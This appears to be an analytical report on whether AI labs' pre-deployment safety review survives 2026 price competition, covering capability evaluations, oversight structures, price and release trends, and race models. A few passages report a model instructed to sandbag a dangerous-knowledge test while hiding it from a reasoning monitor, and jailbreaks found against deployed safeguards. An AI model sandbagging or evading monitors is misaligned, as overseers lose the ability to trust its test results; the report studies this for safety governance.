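# Will pre-deployment safety review survive price competition among AI labs? Evidence, base rates and indicators

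## What pre-deployment review is and what would count as its survival

Pre-deployment review is the safety work that an AI company does before it releases a new model. The company tests the model for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and may let outsiders test it too. It adds any safeguards that the results show are needed, writes a public report and decides whether to release the model. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind started doing this voluntarily, and much of it is still voluntary in December 2026, although some legal duties now exist.

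Pre-deployment review takes staff and time, and it delays revenue from a finished model. With prices falling and releases coming closer together, companies might drop the review. They might also keep every visible part of it and do the rest less thoroughly, which would be much harder to notice.

### From first tests to release

OpenAI left dated records of its review of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. The rules for that review come from the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a written policy on which test results require which safeguards. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

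Company staff start with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. Most are automated, and OpenAI sets a warning threshold for each in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The threshold was 31%, roughly the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile. On a test of repairing published lab protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. It crossed the thresholds on the other two biology tests for the High level, one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, so that training a model to decline dangerous questions does not make it seem less knowledgeable. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of the harder tests for the Critical level.

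In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened web browser, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that the company had settled on Critical, its first such rating. In the meantime, OpenAI had delayed parts of development and release to build safeguards against malicious users and against the model acting without permission. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

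An outside reviewer, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also examined how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It ran four short evaluations but did not complete those in which the model works on long tasks as an agent, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

The US and UK safety institutes' joint test of o1, another OpenAI model, in late 2024 shows more fully what external testers do. They tested its skills in cyberattack, biology, and software and AI development. NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, describes the methods in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*: question sets, tasks in a virtual environment with software tools, and scientists watching the model work. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British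 team used a partly private set of 47 challenges and found that o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level ones, against 46% for the best comparison model, so the choice of tasks clearly matters. Both teams also had to work around a version of o1 that repeatedly had trouble using its tools, and they warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. They gave OpenAI their findings before the release on December 5 and published them on December 18, calling them preliminary because time and resources had been limited.

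The decision stays inside the company. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results and planned safeguards into reports for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which makes a recommendation to the CEO or a delegate, who then decides. The same leadership appoints the panel, and OpenAI says explicitly that the panel cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit oversight of OpenAI, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that other requests, for more data, had also held models back. The committee has therefore used its power, but the coalition points out that the public does not know when or why.

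Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination and then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the danger, the board and the trust must approve it themselves. The extra approval is sensible because a race makes that argument the most tempting. External testers have no veto at either company.

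### Five layers that can weaken separately

Pre-deployment review has five parts: which tests a company runs, how long and how thoroughly it runs them, how much access it gives outsiders, what it publishes, and whether anyone can use the results to delay a release.

The tests a lab runs depend first on which releases its policy covers. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities jump unexpectedly. A company that ships ten small updates instead of one large one therefore has ten chances to judge the full suite unnecessary. Tests also become less informative as models improve, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests because recent models score too well on them.

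Reviews can also differ in depth. In an April 2025 document, OpenAI distinguishes its automated suite from "deep dives", such as expert probing or trials in a real laboratory, and justifies the automated kind partly by the need to keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment". By OpenAI's own account, then, release pace was already shaping the design of its review. Automated testing isn't necessarily weaker, but it favors what a company can measure quickly.

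The same amount of testing can also provide less assurance than it used to. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra did this on instruction, which is very different from doing it unprompted, but the result still gives reviewers less reason to trust a low score on the same test.

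Outside access is the layer a company can most easily withdraw for a single release. OpenAI promises independent evaluation only for deployments that it thinks warrant deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". In 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models. Where a tester does get in, a basic measure is the access window, the number of days it can use the model before release. (Reports of shrinking windows are a large part of the evidence on how review has changed.)

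Publication mostly means the system card, the document released with a model to report its safety tests. OpenAI published Astra's card on release day and then kept amending it. Six days after release it expanded the stated limitations of its alignment tests, and on September 22 it corrected health scores from a misconfigured evaluation. Amending a card in public is good practice, but it also means that a card can appear on time with some of its analysis unfinished.

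The other layers of review serve little purpose without the power to delay a launch. A company can lose that power without changing its written policy if it commits to a launch date before the results are in.

### Form and substance

Review survives in substance if reviewers still have the time, access and authority to find a danger and change the release. If they lose any of these but reviews still take place and reports still appear, it survives only in form.

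Halden, an invented company, finishes training a model on June 1. A rival has just halved its prices, and Halden's managers have promised customers the new model on June 12. Staff run the full automated test suite over a weekend. The model scores just under the warning threshold in biology, but the version tested refused a fifth of the questions. A safety researcher asks for two weeks of expert testing, and her manager agrees but schedules it for after the launch. A government institute gets access to the model for four days and on the third finds a prompt that defeats the cyber safeguards. Halden's engineers fix the flaw that night, but the institute's access ends before anyone there can test the fix. On June 11 the safety panel meets for an hour and recommends release. Halden releases the model the next day with a ninety-page system card, in which it lists every test and thanks the institute.

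Halden kept the form of review but lost most of the substance. Every sentence in that card could be true, and the review would pass an outsider's checklist. But the study that might have raised the biology rating came after the launch, and nobody independent knew whether the patch worked. The panel could have delayed the launch only by breaking a promise to customers the next morning.

Pre-deployment review counts as surviving if it would detect a dangerous model in time and change its release. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, because a harmless model passes strong and weak reviews alike. An on-schedule launch is therefore poor evidence either way. Better evidence is whether testers had the final version, whether anyone independent rechecked the fixes, and whether the company's reviews have ever changed a release.

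Real cases tend to fall in between. In April 2026 the UK institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified severe jailbreak. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the institute could not properly test that final version and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word to go on. The article is right about the launch version, but it slightly undersells the review, since the institute found a real flaw and OpenAI changed the product because of it.

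### Norm, policy and law

How easily a company can abandon any of this depends on whether a norm, a company policy or a law requires it. A norm is a shared expectation, and a company that breaks it damages its reputation and perhaps loses staff. A company policy is a written promise that the company can rewrite. Anthropic describes its own as voluntary, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A law binds the company whether or not the company still agrees with it.

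California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so the law partly enforces whatever each company chooses to put in it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain compared the two and found promises in the Preparedness Framework that the legal document lacks, including one to stop development when a model reaches a Critical threshold. OpenAI could drop those promises at much less legal risk than promises in the legal document.

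The norm is recent. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Between those dates, more than fifty outside specialists probed the model at OpenAI's request, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, and OpenAI published the first version of its own in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to adopt such frameworks, and four more joined later.

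Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Three companies had therefore promised safeguards without saying when they would hold a model back. Legislators then borrowed from the frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

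### Base rates and hazard rates

Forecasting whether a practice will last usually starts with similar past cases. Suppose someone wants to know whether a new café will close within five years, and 30 of the 50 cafés that opened earlier in the same town did. Those 50 cafés are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn a frequency from. The base rate is how often the event happened in that class, which here is 30 in 50, or 60%.

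A hazard rate also accounts for how long each café stayed open. If the twenty survivors traded for the full five years and the others lasted 70 years between them, there were thirty closures in 170 café-years, or about 0.18 per café-year. If that rate stays constant, the chance of lasting *t* years is $e^{-0.18t}$, which gives about 70% for two years and 41% for five. Assuming a constant rate is often a mistake, since cafés tend to fail early. But a hazard rate lets us count cases with unequal histories together, including cafés that opened last spring.

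Calculating a base rate is easy, but people disagree about which cases to include, such as all cafés or only those with a cheaper rival across the street. The narrower class fits better but leaves fewer cases to count. This problem is acute for AI companies, where one might count weakened safety pledges per company-year. Anthropic's framework, the oldest, took effect on September 19, 2023, so by December 2026 the twelve companies on METR's list had fewer than forty company-years between them.

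## How fast prices and release intervals have fallen

AI prices are falling and labs are releasing new models more often, but estimates of how fast differ enormously, mostly because people measure different things.

### Three prices

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, and publish list prices per million tokens. They charge different rates for input (what the customer sends), output (what the model writes) and cached input (text already processed and stored). The cost of a task depends on these prices and on how many tokens the model uses. The constant-capability price is the lowest price for a fixed level of performance from any model.

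These prices can move in opposite directions. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 could do it with about 5 million. Each token cost roughly three times as much, yet the total bill fell to about a third, by the figures in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

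The best-documented estimate of the constant-capability price comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper they first posted in November 2025. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and multiplied the tokens by the lowest list prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

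$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon$$

where $t$ is time in years and the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the yearly change in log price between models with the same score, so a value of about −2.3 would mean a tenfold fall. The main analysis covers only models that were a good deal when they came out, in the sense that no earlier model was both better and cheaper.

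On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and on competition mathematics, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it rests on 21 price points, compared with 138 for GPQA Diamond. These figures are averages, and on GPQA Diamond the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

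In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found a faster decline, with the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill falling by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing. Its example is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did equally well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates this as a roughly 725-fold drop. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, just under 18 months after the starting date. If the calculation uses the price after that cut, as the dates suggest,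 the cut accounts for a factor of five of the drop.

Other estimates are higher. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. An older Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone, but it compared prices per token and so missed the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. Roughly tenfold a year is a fair summary, perhaps more since mid-2025. Even that may overstate the decline, because many cheap models were trained to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall.

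List prices have fallen much more slowly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and fitted an exponential decline to each of three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years among cheap models (under $0.50 per million input tokens) and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. For flagships, which Du defines as models above $5, the fitted half-life was 3.59 years, but time explained only 3% of the variation, so there was practically no trend. That is partly due to the definition, because when a company cuts a flagship's price below $5, the model leaves the tier and the cut isn't counted there. Even in the cheap tier, prices fell less than twofold a year, so most of the tenfold fall in the constant-capability price has come from better models at a given list price.

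Meanwhile, the newest models have become more expensive to run, and therefore to test, even as the price of the previous year's level of ability has kept falling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a frontier model through a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

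### The price war of 2026

In mid-July 2026 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was considering a 75% price cut to win back ground from Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models, according to Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*. The cuts began two weeks later. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, compiled the main list prices, in dollars per million tokens:

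| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month offer | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
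| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

Anthropic also dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-range model, on August 10.

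The input and output prices of the most expensive models did not fall. OpenAI's flagship became more expensive when Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of its range. But 26 days after launching Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price, and Woolf found the two models comparable in his own use.

Anthropic kept input and output prices the same from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cached input by 75%. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so cached text makes up nearly all of what it processes. Woolf estimates that the cut made Fable 70 to 75% cheaper for this work.

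Businesses are paying less per token, though the drop is smaller than the headline price cuts. The average price American firms paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp that Fortune (2026) reported in September. Part of that fall comes from customers switching to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% in early August to 45% in September.

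Much of the pressure on prices comes from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In April, DeepSeek released V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, when OpenAI had no small model at that price. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, it published a chart of quality against cost per task. Woolf reads the chart as showing that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at Luna's old price. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for Claude Sonnet 5 (Liu, 2026, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. Woolf also counts Google and Meta among the rivals whose models are close enough substitutes to hold prices down.

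It is less clear how much business the Chinese companies have taken. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August were Chinese. But Liu notes that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty task categories. Tabarrok thinks people exaggerate the threat from open models, since American companies are also quickly cutting the price of any given level of performance.

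### Efficiency or margin

Suppose a company charges a dollar for a task that costs 40 cents to serve. If its engineers halve the serving cost, the company can charge 80 cents and still make 60 cents a task. If it cuts the price to 80 cents without lowering the serving cost, it makes 40 cents, which leaves less money per sale for everything else, including safety review.

Anthropic and OpenAI both attribute their September price cuts to lower running costs. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 is cheaper to serve than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited "improvements in caching and inference" (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Nolan that the price war was also reducing the two companies' ability to profit.

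Most of the long-run fall in prices comes from greater efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of serving them because any hosting company can offer them. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, a larger effect than either hardware or competition. Better chips alone could not have caused the fall, since AI chip performance per dollar has grown only 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But the pricing data in *The Price of Progress* end in November 2025, before the price war.

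Some of the 2026 price cuts look more like reductions in margin than in cost. OpenAI reduced Luna's price fivefold 34 days after announcing the model. Engineers can make an existing model cheaper to serve, but a fivefold gain in five weeks would be extraordinary, so OpenAI had probably launched Luna with a large markup or decided to sell it close to cost. Earlier reasoning models may also have had large markups. In early 2025 DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, and Du infers that much of the premium on reasoning models had reflected market power. Opus 5.5 is different because it was a new model and Anthropic had a specific technical explanation for the lower price.

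Company-wide accounts can't settle the question, because they mix the cost of serving customers with the cost of training new models. TheStreet Pro's *More Tales From Nvidia*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI lost $12.3 billion on $6.7 billion of revenue in one quarter, and that its operating loss grew by $3 billion from the previous quarter while revenue grew by about $1 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reports that both companies were also planning to go public and needed to show investors a sustainable business.

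These losses make money tight, but a price cut is weak evidence about a company's total budget. By October, customers on Vercel, a platform for accessing models, were paying 43% of the April price per token, but Woolf points out that their total spending had gone up. A lower price is therefore not in itself evidence that a company has cut back on review.

### Release intervals

How often AI companies release a major model depends on what counts as major. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The widest count, Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), comes from an AI research tool that extracted 223 releases by ten companies from a public tracker. Berjikly, in *Still So Early*, looked only at the three leading American companies. The average gaps in days are:

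| Count | What it includes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, part-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | All tracked models, ten companies | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Segreto | Flagships, seven companies | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Berjikly | Major models, three companies | 51 | – | – | 15 |
| Segreto | Anthropic only | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Segreto | OpenAI only | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The gaps between releases across the industry are short largely because more companies are releasing models, as Segreto points out. If eight companies each release a model every two months, one appears about every week without any of them rushing. The gap between one company's releases matters more to whether review survives, because the same staff have to test each of its models.

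Even a careful count of frontier releases involves judgment. Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had not shipped a frontier language model since April 2025. But Epoch AI's table of models includes Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, which scored not far behind the leading models of the time.

Release intervals are safer to measure with a narrow, fixed rule and published dates that anyone can check. For Anthropic's top models alone (the Opus and Fable lines), the dates in Epoch AI's table and Woolf's timeline give an average gap of 93 days between May and November 2025 and 43 days from then until Opus 5.5 in September 2026. That supports Segreto's finding that Anthropic's interval has roughly halved. On this count, OpenAI's main line, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, has not sped up since August 2025. The gaps ending in 2025 were 98 and 28 days, an average of 63, and those ending in 2026 were 84,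 49, 64 and 69 days, an average of 67. If GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol are also counted, the 2026 average drops to 49 days.

The narrow rule leaves few intervals to average, but it picks out the releases most likely to need a full review. A wider count includes many small updates, which OpenAI's framework doesn't necessarily cover.

The acceleration may also have slowed in 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found no trend in the major companies' monthly releases after November 2025. Keenable's total for the first seven months of 2026 is equivalent to about 94 releases a year, only slightly more than the 84 in 2025. Segreto notes that part of the earlier acceleration came from companies learning to release small updates instead of saving everything for one large launch, a change they can make only once.

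Reviews can be long even when releases are frequent. A company that releases a model every 30 days can review each one for 90 days if three reviews overlap, though it will need about three times the staff it would need to review one model at a time. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1 and told Fortune that the new model had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. Anthropic is the only source for this, but the release dates are consistent with it.

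### Time in first place

The best AI model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The figure comes from Jaeho Lee's analysis, published by Epoch AI on July 2, 2026. It uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for a little over three months.

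In the later part of that period, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, new top scores in Epoch AI's table came 61, 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days apart. The median gap is about six and a half weeks, close to Lee's figure, and the gaps show no clear downward trend.

The other popular figure, 41 days, has a much weaker basis. Tunguz (2026) wrote in July that the average frontier model "maintains its crown for 41 days", citing an earlier post of his own. That post listed four cases of one company catching up with another, which took 366, 11, 141 and 41 days. The 41 days is only the last case, DeepSeek matching a rival's reasoning ability in early 2025, and the average of the four is about 140 days. Aigazine relays another figure from a different ranking, an average of 35 days in first place since mid-2023.

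A change of leader can also mean very little. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it scored 161.0 on the Epoch index against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and each model's uncertainty range spans more than ten points. Jumps of three points or more are rarer. Tunguz, using a different index, put the median time between them at about three and a half months.

However, customers leave quickly. According to Tunguz, AI models keep from under 10% to about 40% of their new customers after five months, while ordinary software companies keep roughly 90%.

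## How competition can reduce review, and when it does not

Price competition could weaken pre-deployment review in three ways. Thinner margins leave a company less money for testing, and a delayed launch loses sales to rivals. A company's review can also start to look excessive once a rival releases a similar model after less review. Rough estimates are possible for the first two effects. The third is harder to measure, and the evidence on it is mostly game theory plus one recent experiment.

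### What review costs

None of the leading AI companies appears to publish what it spends on review, whether on staff, computing or outside contracts. The available figures cover safety research in general. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort on aligning superintelligent AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that gives 5% of its computing power to safety, but that share is an assumption and covers far more than tests before release.

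Automated tests can cost very little. *StealthBench* (2026), which tests how stealthily AI agents hack, ran eight models a total of 771 times and used a panel of three models to score the results, all for $345. Harder tests of more expensive models can cost thousands of dollars per task, as OpenAI's runs of o3 on ARC-AGI did. Most of the cost of expert probing and laboratory trials is salaries. Government institutes test at public expense, though the company still has to set up their access and answer their questions.

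A three-week review would cost about $22 million, on the deliberately high guess that it needs 200 people, each costing $1 million a year, and $10 million of computing, enough for more than 3,000 tasks at o3's price. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, relays audited figures from press reports showing that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. Thirty such reviews a year would equal about 2% of those costs. Since OpenAI's revenue doesn't cover its costs, investors are in effect paying for its safety tests, and they can continue to after a price cut.

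Investors may become less patient once the companies are public. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep offering better models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases. These reports give reason to expect pressure on review, but they don't show that any company has cut its review budget.

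Chips may limit safety review more than money does. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A chip running a safety test can't train a model or serve a customer. Price cuts can make the shortage worse by raising usage. As prices fell between April and October 2026, customers on Vercel more than doubled the tokens they bought. More efficient serving offsets some of that increase, but perhaps not all.

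How much a chip shortage harms review depends on whether the chips for review come from customers or research. In Gan's model, taking computing power from customers for safety work doesn't delay new capabilities, but taking it from research does. A company short of chips could likewise run its tests on capacity meant for customers and still launch on time. It might not even need that capacity, because at least 73% of one lab's computing spending, according to its 2026 accounts, went to uses other than serving paying customers. However, more chips can't speed up some tests, such as a trial with novices in a real laboratory.

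### What delay costs

If a model would lead for seven weeks, roughly the recent median, a three-week review takes up 43% of that lead. This assumes that the company can't start the review until the model is otherwise ready to sell, and that the rival's launch date is fixed. If two of the three weeks overlap with other work needed for the launch, the company loses only one week, or 14% of the lead. If the rival also spends three weeks on review, its model arrives three weeks later too, and the first company keeps its full seven weeks. The same review would have taken up less than 6% of GPT-4's year-long lead.

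A lab that loses weeks in first place to a delay still keeps most of its revenue, because customers go on using the previous model. A $2 trillion valuation of Anthropic would be about 31 times its annualized revenue in July, according to Morningstar, which implies revenue of roughly $65 billion a year, or $1.2 billion a week. If a new model would raise that revenue by 5%, a three-week delay costs about $190 million, more than eight times the high guess for the direct cost of the review. The two costs would be equal if the new model raised revenue by only about 0.6%.

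The true cost of delay could be lower. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, and a company that already sells all its computing capacity can't sell much more by releasing a better model. The cost could also be higher if customers who leave during the delay don't come back.

Price competition has little effect on the direct cost of review, but it can raise the cost of delay. Suppose a company's new model would earn $100 million a week in profit and its old one earns $60 million. A week's delay costs the difference, $40 million. If rivals' price cuts reduce the old model's profit to $30 million, a week's delay costs $70 million. But if the price war also cuts the new model's profit to $60 million, the cost of delay falls to $30 million. In 2026 the prices of cheaper models fell while flagships' list prices held, which looks more like the first case, where only the old model's profit falls. The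 match is imperfect, because OpenAI undercut its own flagship within a month.

Releasing a product later can even help a company. Later entrants can build on the leader's research and learn from how the market received its product, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three were at OpenAI. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that holds for AI, companies have less to fear from a delay than they may think.

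### When a rival sets the standard

A company can shorten its review even when it has plenty of money and time, because a rival's release changes what its staff consider reasonable. If a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere with weaker safeguards, holding back one more model prevents little harm. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used a version of this argument to explain why the company had dropped its promise to pause. He argued that a company that stopped alone would only change who led the race.

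The argument is often correct for a single release. But every company can use it, and each release becomes the comparison for the next. If each company accepts 10% more risk than the last release carried, the accepted risk nearly doubles after seven releases, even though nobody has made a drastic decision.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models this kind of race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety effort $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is $c - s$, and the team furthest ahead wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

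A team gets 1 if it succeeds, $1 - e$ if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the team's enmity towards the other teams. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large $\mu$ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of $n$ teams cuts its safety effort by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

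$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With $\mu = 1$ and maximum enmity, two teams settle on $s = 0.5$ and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams it ends in disaster 80% of the time.

If every team knows every team's capability, the only capability gap that matters is the gap $\Delta$ between the top two. The runner-up could win by taking far fewer precautions than the leader. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety effort to $s = \Delta/e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At that level, the runner-up would rather lose than take the extra risk needed to win. With a gap of 0.2 and maximum enmity ($e = 1$), the leader's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take large risks.

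For $\mu = 2$, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of skill is $\mu = 5$ and enmity is $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

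It is more surprising that information raises the risk in the model, but this does not necessarily count against publishing test results. The information in the model is about capability, which AI companies already advertise through benchmark scores. A system card also gives rivals information about safety effort, and the model includes no way for a team to show that it is being careful.

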